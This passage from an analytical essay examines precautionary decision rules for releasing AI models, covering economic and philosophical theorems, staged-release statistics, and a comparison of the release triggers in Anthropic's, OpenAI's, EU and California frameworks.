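| | Value if the company learns nothing | Value if it learns the truth | Better than publishing now if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then decide | 1 | 7 | 33% |
| Host the model, then decide | 1.4 | 7.4 | 27% |

The difference in L, the chance of revealing the truth, will usually matter more than the difference in costs. If an idle year has a 20 percent chance of revealing the truth and a year of hosting has an 80 percent chance, the idle year is worth 2.2 and hosting is worth 6.2. Publishing immediately is worth 3, which is better than the idle year but much worse than hosting.

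After a year in which it learned nothing, the company faces the same decision again. It should ignore the 2 it has already lost and wait another year only if that year has more than a one in three chance of revealing whether the model is harmful. Even with nothing left to learn, the company should keep the weights private if publishing a harmful model would lose 100 instead of 60, because publishing without further information would then be worth −1.

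Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD describes one that found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered much less than more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. Similarly, a company that carefully estimates L may find that its decision depends mostly on whether the loss is really 60.

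### When expected discoveries favor going faster

Publishing weights is all or nothing, but many decisions are about quantity, such as how many hospitals should adopt a new model this year. For these, the prospect of learning more can be an argument for going faster. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product that people use in two periods and that may turn out to be harmful in the second. The damage depends on accumulated use:

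damage = x × (d × c₁ + c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of the product people use in each period, d is the share of early use that is still harmful later, and x is the unknown severity. They compared two societies that face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about x before the second period. In their interpretation, the precautionary principle has economic support if the society that expects to learn uses less of the product in the first period.

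The prospect of better information about a product's dangers gives people reasons to use more of it now and reasons to use less. They will be able to avoid the product if it is dangerous and use it freely if it is safe, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But future use will depend heavily on what scientists discover, which makes the future more variable, and cautious people prepare for that by using less today.

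Let v be the utility of consumption in the second period. The strength of the first effect depends on risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and that of the second on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces early use if

P ≥ 2A

The proof covers a common family of utility functions, small risks, and risks with only two possible severities. With other utility functions, better information can lead to either more or less precaution, depending on the risk.

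For the standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption. The condition then becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which holds only when γ is at most 1. It could easily fail, because published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and economists would need a value of about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the best information considered reduced early use from 10 to 4. When people couldn't remove the accumulated harm faster than it decayed, early use fell below 2. With γ = 1, better information changed early use only because of this constraint. With γ = 2, the effects of better information and the constraint opposed each other, and slightly better information sometimes reduced early use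 and sometimes increased it.

Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis". This doesn't affect the example of publishing the weights, where the company can use new information only if it hasn't published yet. But expecting scientists to know more soon isn't by itself a reason to slow a gradual rollout. The company also needs evidence that early use does harm it can't reverse, for example because hospitals dismiss the staff who used to do the model's work.

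### Steel's proportionality requirement

Steel requires the chosen measure to be proportional, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule can't recommend a measure that it would also recommend against. Suppose a rule forbids anything that might help someone plan a biological attack, and a company proposes to publish its most dangerous test questions, with the answers, so that outsiders can check its filter. The rule couldn't consistently recommend publishing them, because that might help an attacker too.

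Efficiency requires the company to choose the least costly consistent measure that provides a given degree of protection. In the next table, a harmful model does damage of 1,000, and each measure costs the same whether or not the model is harmful. The last column compares the filter with doing nothing, and each other measure with the one in the row above.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the damage it prevents | Worth the extra cost if the probability of harm exceeds |
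|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Vetted customers only | 4 | 99% | 3.3% |
| Withhold the model | 10 | 100% | 60% |

A company that wants to prevent 90 percent of the damage should choose the filter, since the other measures cost more. If it wants to prevent 99 percent, it should restrict the model to vetted customers. Efficiency doesn't determine which target is right, a criticism Munthe (2015) makes of Steel in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*. The two requirements limit which measures a precautionary rule can justify, but many rules satisfy them, and some are far more demanding than others.

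### How high a price is justified

If the company knows the probability and can put a finite value on the damage, it can settle the question using the last column of the table. Otherwise, it needs another limit on what Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls the price of precaution. This price includes the direct cost of a measure, any new risks it creates and the benefits it delays. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, adds that failing to take precautions also has a moral price, so an acceptable rule has to balance the two.

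The balance is hardest to strike for the largest harms. If the damage in the table were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, withholding the model would be worth the extra cost at any probability above 0.06 percent. If the harm is human extinction, counted as an unlimited loss, no cost is too high, and the same reasoning applies to every other threat of that size. Munthe compares such threats to black holes because each could absorb all the time and money people have.

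One of his proposals is to look for an option that is good enough. In his example of a new farm biotechnology, the options range from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of ecological research in between. If a moderate amount of research is good enough, doing less is irresponsible and doing more is much harder to justify. How long to wait also depends on the alternatives. A new treatment for a serious disease should be delayed less if patients have no other therapy than if they already have a decent one. By the same reasoning, an AI model that is slightly better than one already in safe use can wait longer than the first model able to do something people urgently need.

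Munthe admits that he hasn't worked out what makes an option good enough. Always choosing the middle of the range doesn't work. If people already lived to 300, almost no added risk would be worth taking to reach 400 or 500. If the choice were between living to 30, 40 or 50, none of the options would be good enough.

He has slightly more confidence in a practical solution, setting the end points and exit points of a precaution in advance. People are reluctant to begin an ambitious project that has no clear end, and once they begin, they keep finding reasons to continue. Fixed limits help with both problems. He accepts that the exact limits will be somewhat arbitrary. Someone who believes the harm has no limit can object that an arbitrary stopping point might come just before the crucial discovery. That could happen, but a company or government that expects a measure to last forever may never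 adopt it.

### Lifting a measure against an identified hazard

If the company held its model back because the probability of H was above the bar, it can release the model when tests bring the probability below the bar. It can also raise the bar, originally about 1 percent, by adding a safeguard. With the earlier filter, which stops 90 percent of the damage, releasing the model is worth

9 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 9 − 109p

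This is positive for any p below about 8.3 percent. Even the pessimistic advisers, who put p at 5 percent, could then support a release. If the filter stopped only half the damage, the threshold would be about 1.8 percent and they couldn't. The lifting condition should therefore specify how well the filter must work against people trying to get around it, and reinstate the restriction if somebody succeeds.

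The condition should also limit how often the company can repeat a test. At d′ = 2, about 3 percent of harmful models fail to set off the trigger by chance. If a company could take ten independent tests and keep the best result, a harmful model would have a 26 percent chance of passing. Counting all the results together prevents the company from gaining this advantage.

### Lifting a measure when no test can show absence

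No test result can show that a model has no unidentified hazards, so the condition for lifting the measure has to depend on something else. The simplest choice is a date. This fits Munthe's advice about end points, and Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* also supports it, because governments rarely remove a regulation once it exists. But a date passing provides no evidence about the hazard, and a developer can simply wait.

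A record of use without surprises is evidence. Suppose each user has the same small chance h of causing a new kind of incident in a month. The chance of seeing none in n user-months is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

h ≈ 3 / n

as the highest value that a clean record leaves plausible. If 10,000 people use a model for a month without a surprise, h could still be 0.03 percent. With 100,000 users, that would mean 30 surprises a month.

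The number of surprises the record can't rule out is always about three times the factor by which the company expands. The table assumes that each stage lasts a month and that the company wants to grow from 10,000 users to 10 million.

| Growth at each step | Surprises a month that the record can't exclude after the next step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 10 |
| 10 times | 30 | 3 |
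| 1,000 times | 3,000 | 1 |

No amount of use at one stage makes a large, sudden expansion safe, but the company can choose a growth rate at which it could handle the surprises. The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that incidents are noticeable. It can fail badly if the company starts with carefully vetted customers and then opens the model to everyone. Like any pilot, a staged release also misses hazards that develop slowly or only at a large scale.

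Outside reviewers can take gaps in the evidence into account, for example by asking whether the early users were typical, whether anyone searched for new hazards, and whether the company has shown that it can withdraw the model quickly. But reviewers may be blamed for a disaster and not for lost benefits, which gives them a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Reviewers paid by the company have a reason to ask for less.

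Combining a set date, a record of use and outside review is probably better than relying on any one of them. The date forces a decision, the record provides evidence for it, and the outside reviewers judge how much that evidence is worth. The rule also has to state what happens if nobody decides in time. For a hosted model with a clean record, moving automatically to the next small step may be acceptable, because the company can still withdraw the model. If the decision is whether to publish weights, they should stay private by default.

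### What a regulatory sandbox can show

A sandbox can limit the number of users and provide an outside reviewer. Regulators first used sandboxes for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Arguments for sandboxes are easier to find than evidence that they prevent harm. The OECD recommends small pilots and regulatory experiments, but its steam engine example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how well they work. In finance, researchers have often studied how much investment participating companies attract, which isn't a measure of safety. Companies also usually volunteer for sandboxes, so participants may be more careful than other companies.

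A sandbox with only a few hundred users is too small to show that a model is ready for general release. If 500 people use a model for six months without a surprise, the record covers 3,000 user-months, and h could still be 0.1 percent. Among a million users, that rate would mean 1,000 incidents a month of kinds not seen in the sandbox. The regulator can still use the sandbox to test the fallback option directly, by staging an incident without warning and measuring how long the company takes to notice it and withdraw the model.

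## Testing a rule for contradiction and paralysis

A precautionary rule can have a sensible trigger, measure and lifting condition and still fail as a whole. It might conflict with other judgments its users accept, forbid every option they have, or take effect only because someone has imagined a catastrophe. A drafter can check for these faults on paper before anyone relies on the rule.

### Peterson's impossibility theorems

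The best-known charge of contradiction comes from Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution, and he claims that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have such outcomes. His main theorem is that four conditions, each of which looks reasonable, can't all hold together:

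- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, prefer the one that is less likely to. This applies only if neither chance is negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- **Archimedes.** Some change in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly make up for a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.
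- **Total order.** Any two options can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The conditions require only judgments of what is more or less likely, but percentages make the conflict easier to see. Suppose that a company can release either a basic or an advanced version of a model, and that a difference of one percentage point counts as large enough.

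| | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Major medical advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Advanced version | 3% | 37% | 60% |

Under the precaution condition, the company has to prefer the basic version. Someone who thinks a sixfold increase in the chance of a medical advance is worth the extra point of risk is accepting a trade-off that the condition rules out. Making the advance even more likely wouldn't change this, because the condition depends only on the risk of catastrophe.

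Peterson's other theorem concerns a cruder rule, which ranks options by their total chance of any catastrophe. Suppose one option has a 4 percent chance of killing a thousand people and a 1 percent chance of killing a million, while another has a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand and a 4 percent chance of killing a million. Both have a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally, although the first is obviously better. The rule is easy to fix by also comparing how bad the catastrophes are.

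Peterson (2007) concludes in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* that the precaution condition should be dropped, because the other three conditions are fundamental to rational choice. Steel disputes the Archimedean condition. He thinks that if people have only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", there is no non-arbitrary way to say which increase in the risk of catastrophe would exactly cancel a given benefit.

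### Ignoring small differences or small risks

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the trade-off doesn't have to be exact, as long as some benefit can at least make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Most defenders of precaution accept this, because they don't want to be absolutists. They can allow such trade-offs by ignoring either small differences in catastrophic risk or catastrophic risks below a threshold. Stefánsson proves that each approach violates a condition he thinks any good rule for public policy should meet.

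Suppose a regulator ignores differences smaller than one percentage point, and a company develops four versions of a model, each much more useful than the last.

| Version | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.2% |

Each upgrade adds only 0.4 points of risk, so the regulator can prefer version 2 to version 1, version 3 to version 2 and version 4 to version 3. But version 4 is 1.2 points riskier than version 1, so the regulator has to prefer version 1 to version 4. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. The regulator could approve all three upgrades and end up with a model it would have refused as a direct replacement for the original.

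Comparing every version with version 1 would prevent this. The regulator would then refuse anything above 2 percent, which is effectively a threshold, and Stefánsson's other result is about thresholds.

Suppose the threshold is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Two companies each want to replace an old model that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a far more useful one that has a 0.6 percent chance. The regulator can approve either replacement on its own. But together the new models have about a 1.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 0.2 percent for the old ones, so the regulator has to prefer keeping both old models. This violates what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the principle that if one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't affect each other, it should be at least as good overall.

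Stefánsson accepts that breaking this condition may not be irrational, but doing so makes the rule hard to use. In his example, an official who approves farm chemicals one at a time could end up with a combination that the rule forbids. To avoid this, she would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever propose.

The same problem could be severe for AI. If a regulator approves 100 models, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 percent. The regulator could divide a fixed total risk among the models, but it would have to guess how many models would come. An annual limit requires less foresight, but a limit of 1 percent a year still allows a risk of almost 40 percent over fifty years.

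### Deep uncertainty and values that can't be compared

Defenders of precaution often say their principle is meant for harder cases, where nobody can rank all the likelihoods or measure lives, nature and money on one scale. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, gives this as a reason to reject the Archimedes condition. If some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for them, the condition is false, and its conflict with precaution is unsurprising.

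Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that a conflict remains even in these cases. His proof assumes only that people can pick at least one acceptable option from any list, not that they can compare every pair of options or every pair of likelihoods. It also doesn't use dominance or transitivity. The contradiction then follows from a single pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a catastrophe, if the option considerably more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. A company accepts such a pair if it can't say whether the advanced model is better or worse than the basic one and concludes that either would do.

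The theorem assumes so little that it is hard to avoid, but it is less damaging than the word "incoherent" suggests. A defender of precaution can consistently say that she would never accept the advanced version, however useful it was, but given the theorem, she must acknowledge this drawback openly.

Stewart also offers a rule that applies trade-offs first and then caution. The company first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility for at least one probability in its range. This test, called E-admissibility, comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The company then applies maxmin expected utility to the remaining options. In the next example, each option's value changes in a straight line between the two ends of the range.

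| | Value at the lowest probability of harm | Value at the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 10 | −4 |
| Hold it back and pay for defenses | −6 | 10 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin expected utility alone would favor holding the model back, since the worst result of doing so is 0. But holding it back is never the best option, because even at the probability where releasing the model and paying for defenses are equally good, each is worth about 2.5. Under Stewart's rule, the company therefore rules out holding the model back. It then releases the model, because the worst result of releasing it is −4, compared with −6 for paying for defenses.

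The result depends on which options are listed. Without the defenses, holding back would be the best option at the higher probabilities, so it would pass the first test and win the second. Adding the defenses changes the company's decision from holding back to releasing, even though the company doesn't choose them. A regulator would therefore have to fix the list in advance, as with minimax regret.

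### What a defender can give up

One escape is to reject continuity, and with it the claim that even a catastrophe is worth risking if its probability is small enough. In the strictest version, avoiding catastrophe always comes first, and benefits only decide between options that are equally good at avoiding it. Stewart describes a proposal of this kind by Paul Bartha and his co-authors, which reverses Stewart's order by putting avoiding catastrophe before maximising expected utility.

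Absolute priority is consistent but extreme. It ranks an option with a 1.000 percent chance of catastrophe above one with a 1.001 percent chance, even if the second would also cure most cancers. Other benefits count only when the risks are exactly tied, which is rare, and treating nearly equal risks as ties brings back the circle of upgrades. Stefánsson finds a complete ban on trade-offs too implausible to discuss seriously. He notes that most people support AI research because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses, even though it plausibly increases the chance of a catastrophe.

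Peterson's own solution is to use precaution to decide what to believe instead of what to do. He discusses a 2006 drug trial in London in which researchers gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers at almost the same time, and all six became critically ill. If the researchers had assumed that the untested drug was dangerous, they would probably have treated one volunteer and waited before treating the next. A risk assessor who follows Peterson's advice prefers false alarms to misses, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe usually does more harm than wrongly believing that it is hazardous.

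Critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that discounting reassuring evidence, but not alarming evidence, could distort people's beliefs and eventually do more harm than good. An AI company that exaggerated the danger of biological attacks might spend too little on other hazards. The evidence threshold described earlier provides similar caution without changing anyone's beliefs.

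Precaution can also be a requirement on how people decide. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, which discusses AI in human genomics, describes the principle as a general guide to policymaking rather than a definitive decision-making tool. For example, a company might have to commission an outside search for hazards before it releases a model. Such a requirement doesn't rank options by their chance of catastrophe, so the theorems don't apply to it. After the search, the company still needs another rule for deciding whether to release the model.

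A rule can fall under Stewart's theorem even if it is called a constraint. His proof concerns which options are acceptable, not how anyone ranks them, so it covers a constraint that rules out whichever option has the considerably higher chance of catastrophe. It doesn't cover a constraint that rules out any release that lacks a fallback option, because a company can apply that constraint without comparing the chances of catastrophe.

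### Do the theorems apply to unidentified hazards?

Peterson's framework assigns outcomes to each option in every possible state. Boyer-Kassem objects that three of the four conditions therefore require the decision-maker to know the state space, while many supporters of precaution think it matters most when she doesn't. He cites work by Stirling and David Gee, whose examples include the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans. In both cases, an effect that earlier assessments had left out surprised people.

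Stefánsson concedes that the framework doesn't model people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete. He thinks the results still matter because nobody has yet produced a plausible and precise decision rule for that situation. Stewart replies that the listed outcomes can be vague and provisional, and he doubts that precaution has any interesting use without some description of them.

Both sides seem partly right, because the answer depends on how the rule treats the missing hazards. A company could add the catch-all "some catastrophe we haven't thought of" to its table and judge that one release is more likely to cause it than another. Stefánsson allows such judgments, and gives the example of an official who thinks solar geoengineering makes an unforeseen bad outcome more likely but can't say by how much. If the company then prefers the release with the smaller chance of an unforeseen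 catastrophe, the theorems apply as they would to a biological attack.

Grant and Quiggin's trigger doesn't require such a comparison, so it avoids Peterson's contradiction. But the preferences they later proposed to justify it have the same drawback as absolute priority, because they rank any option that could have unforeseen bad outcomes below the worst loss on the list.

### When every option is risky

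A rule can also be consistent and still forbid every option. Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because they require people to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm, and every option carries some risk. In a line quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, he concludes that the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between".

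Critics of precaution have many examples of precautions that could themselves cause harm. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, mention that banning pesticides in developing countries may spread malaria, and that limiting nuclear power could leave future generations short of energy. Slowing AI raises the same difficulty. A delay might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also postpone a treatment that would have saved many lives, or let a less careful developer take the lead.

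The usual reply is Steel's consistency requirement, that a rule must not recommend a measure it also forbids. To see how much this requirement helps, suppose a rule forbids every option that might kill more than a certain number of people.

| Option | Limit of 1,000 deaths | Limit of 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model | Forbidden, because it might help with a biological attack | Forbidden, because the attack might start a pandemic |
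| One company delays for three months | Forbidden, because a treatment might arrive too late | Forbidden, if a careless rival might release an equally dangerous model |
| All developers delay for three months | Forbidden, because a treatment might arrive too late | Allowed |
| Release with a filter for dangerous biology | Forbidden, because the model might help with another kind of attack | Allowed, if the filter is reliable |

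With a limit of 1,000 deaths, the consistency requirement stops the rule from recommending a delay but leaves no other option. The rule no longer contradicts itself, but it still doesn't help anyone decide. The higher limit of 10 million deaths solves the problem because it treats the two kinds of harm differently. A three-month delay would cause 10 million deaths only if the delayed treatment would have prevented roughly two thirds of all deaths in the world during those months.

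Even with the higher limit, the rule also forbids a ten-year delay to a treatment that might save a million lives a year. It supports a delay by one company only if there is good reason to think that no careless rival will catch up. A drafter can find these problems by applying the rule's trigger to each measure it might recommend, with the same limit and standard of evidence. If the rule forbids every measure, the limit is too low or the list of measures is too short.

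Some defenders of precaution distinguish between imposing a risk and withholding a benefit. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss an argument by Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur that precaution is mandatory when serious harm might fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk. Someone may be free to play Russian roulette with his own life, but not with another person's, however small the chance of death. On this view, releasing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a useful one, because the public never agreed to the danger. The distinction helps, but patients waiting for a treatment haven't agreed to a delay either. And a rule against imposing even a very small chance of death on others would forbid driving.

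*Social Listening and its Issues* offers another defense, pointing out that lawyers never apply the precautionary principle alone. They read it together with other legal principles and tests, which keep it from being taken to extremes. This is a fair defense of a broad treaty principle, but it doesn't help a company whose safety policy contains no other principles. That company would have to write the necessary limits into the policy. Sunstein himself has softened his position and, according to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, accepted in 2021 that the principle has some role.

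### Far-fetched catastrophes

The word "might" in the rule above is still a problem. If it covers anything someone can imagine, a story about the model secretly starting a nuclear war is enough to forbid its release. Someone else can claim that only this model could prevent such a war, which is enough to forbid withholding it. Raising the limit on deaths doesn't help, because anyone can imagine more of them. Companies could also exploit the rule by inventing dangers in their competitors' products.

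Precautionary rules therefore need a minimum standard of plausibility. The simplest is to ignore any catastrophe whose probability is below a fixed level, which lawyers and risk analysts call a *de minimis* threshold. This standard is clear, but it requires a probability that may not exist, and the result can depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are 20 ways a model might help with a biological attack, each with a probability of 0.05 percent. A threshold of 0.1 percent would exclude them all, even though together they could add up to 1 percent.

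Boyer-Kassem found a similar fault in Peterson's precaution condition, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant. With some numbers added, one method has a 4 percent chance of killing the team in one kind of accident. The other has a 2 percent chance of killing them in each of five kinds, or 10 percent in total. The condition favors the second method if the five accidents are counted separately, but the first if they are grouped together. Stefánsson replies that even some standard decision theories depend on how people divide up the states. A drafter can avoid the worst cases by defining a hazard by its effect, such as a biological attack, and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen.

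Other standards require reasons instead of a number. UNESCO's version of the principle applies to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". Steel discusses a rule that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to a catastrophe. The European Commission's standard, quoted in *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation*, requires a preliminary scientific evaluation to have found "reasonable grounds for concern". The nuclear war story would fail all three unless someone could explain how the model would start the war. Help with a biological attack would probably pass, as it did under Resnik's test of plausibility.

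The Commission's version is the easiest to apply, because it specifies a procedure as well as a standard. It also gives a lot of power to whoever does the evaluation. Peterson's epistemic approach spreads that power more widely. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, it includes an "ecumenical principle" that an assessment should consider the views of all experts. This helps keep a lone specialist from being ignored when she has noticed something important. But if her opinion were enough to trigger a restriction, one person could stop a release, so it makes more sense to let her demand an investigation instead.

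It is reasonable to ask for a plausible mechanism when somebody claims to have identified a hazard, but unidentified hazards would always fail that test. When companies first sold CFCs, nobody had described how they could damage the ozone layer, so a rule that required a mechanism would not have applied. For unidentified hazards, the plausibility standard should apply to the claim that the list of known hazards is incomplete. A run of new types of incident, or an outside search that keeps finding new failures, would support that claim, but a vivid story about the end of the world would not.

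## Judging the triggers AI companies and legislators have adopted

AI developers began writing precautionary triggers in 2023, and legislators followed. The table below applies six questions to four documents in force at the start of December 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary company policies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act binds the developers of the largest models.

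| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU code of practice | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazards does it name? | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the developer finds | Help with such weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control |
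| What fires it? | Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI decides that a model has reached "High" or "Critical" | The developer finds a risk unacceptable, or expects to soon | An incident of a listed type |
| Who must prove what? | Anthropic argues that the benefits justify the risks, and approves its own argument | OpenAI's leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient | The developer explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable | The developer publishes a safety framework and follows it |
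| Which measure follows? | Safeguards, and a delay in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | A report to the state |
| How does the measure end? | For a delay, when the safety argument is strong enough or Anthropic loses its lead | When OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | When the risk is acceptable | Nothing to lift |
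| Does anything fire for an unidentified hazard? | A published analysis if a model is much more capable than earlier ones | No | A duty to search for further risks | A report, if the incident fits a listed type |

A developer's list of hazards is probably incomplete, but none of these rules restricts a model for that reason. The rules' triggers for identified hazards are more developed, and companies have already used several.

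### What "cannot rule out" means as a decision rule

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but couldn't rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

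Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time supported this decision. The company could release a model without the extra safeguards only if it made an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A lack of evidence for safety was enough to trigger the extra safeguards, but only for hazards the company had described.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the safeguards so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological attack would more likely involve many users getting around the filters than an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but the change shows that a company can keep a trigger while changing the safeguards it requires.

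OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes a plan to prepare as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The success rate of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

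On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the next level, Critical, for an unreleased model called Astra. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it rated the model Critical. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

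Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would restrict every model, because no test can reduce a probability to zero. In practice, the company asks whether the evidence against a dangerous capability is strong enough. It applies the 5 percent convention in reverse, assuming that the model is harmful and releasing it without restrictions only if no more than 5 percent of harmful models would score as low as this one did.

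The next table applies this rule to the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them harmful, where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| d′ | Harmless models that set off the trigger | Cost if the company must rule out harm | Cost if it must find significant evidence of harm | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | about 590 | about 1,850 | about 580 |
| 1 | 74% | about 950 | about 3,750 | about 910 |
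| 0.2 | 93% | about 1,130 | about 4,680 | 950 |

A rule that requires harm to be ruled out works almost as well as the best cutoff if the test is reasonably good, but this depends on how bad a miss is. If a miss were only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's loss at d′ = 1 would be about 720, compared with about 230 for the usual convention.

The "cannot rule out" rule, like maxmin expected utility, depends only on the pessimistic end of the evidence, but it also ignores the measure's drawbacks, which maxmin takes into account. Ignoring them does little harm if the measure is a filter, which in the earlier example was worth adding at a probability of about 0.1 percent, but is much harder to justify if the measure is withholding the model. Companies have mostly used the rule for filters, security and limits on access, where it makes sense.

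### When Anthropic would delay a model

The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter about unready safeguards. It committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry.

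Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The case for pausing while rivals continue is strongest where the pause changes what those rivals do.

The current policy commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but hasn't promised one.

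These conditions leave Anthropic free to proceed when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas under the earlier "cannot rule out" standard, uncertainty about a model's abilities was a reason for precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation applies.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If better hardware and methods would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it roughly 81 times as effective, because two years of progress would fit into one.

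The threshold's wording matters because METR's confidence interval for the recent acceleration at Anthropic included a doubling. A company that had to rule out a doubling couldn't do so on this evidence, but Anthropic's threshold requires it to determine that one has happened or is coming. METR's comparison doesn't exactly match the policy's, which also uses the fastest earlier period of sustained progress as a baseline. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI is only compensating for a slowdown from other causes.

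The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, show a similar change. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against this danger.

CB-2 covers novel weapons whose consequences could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true, because a model can speed up such a team without replacing the specialist. But it would have been hard to call Mythos 5 "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic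 had also revised the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier, saying it did so to track the danger better.

Even if Anthropic found that a model had crossed CB-2, that alone wouldn't commit it to withholding the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise governments on detecting such attacks. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't steal or misuse the model.

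### What OpenAI's framework can measure

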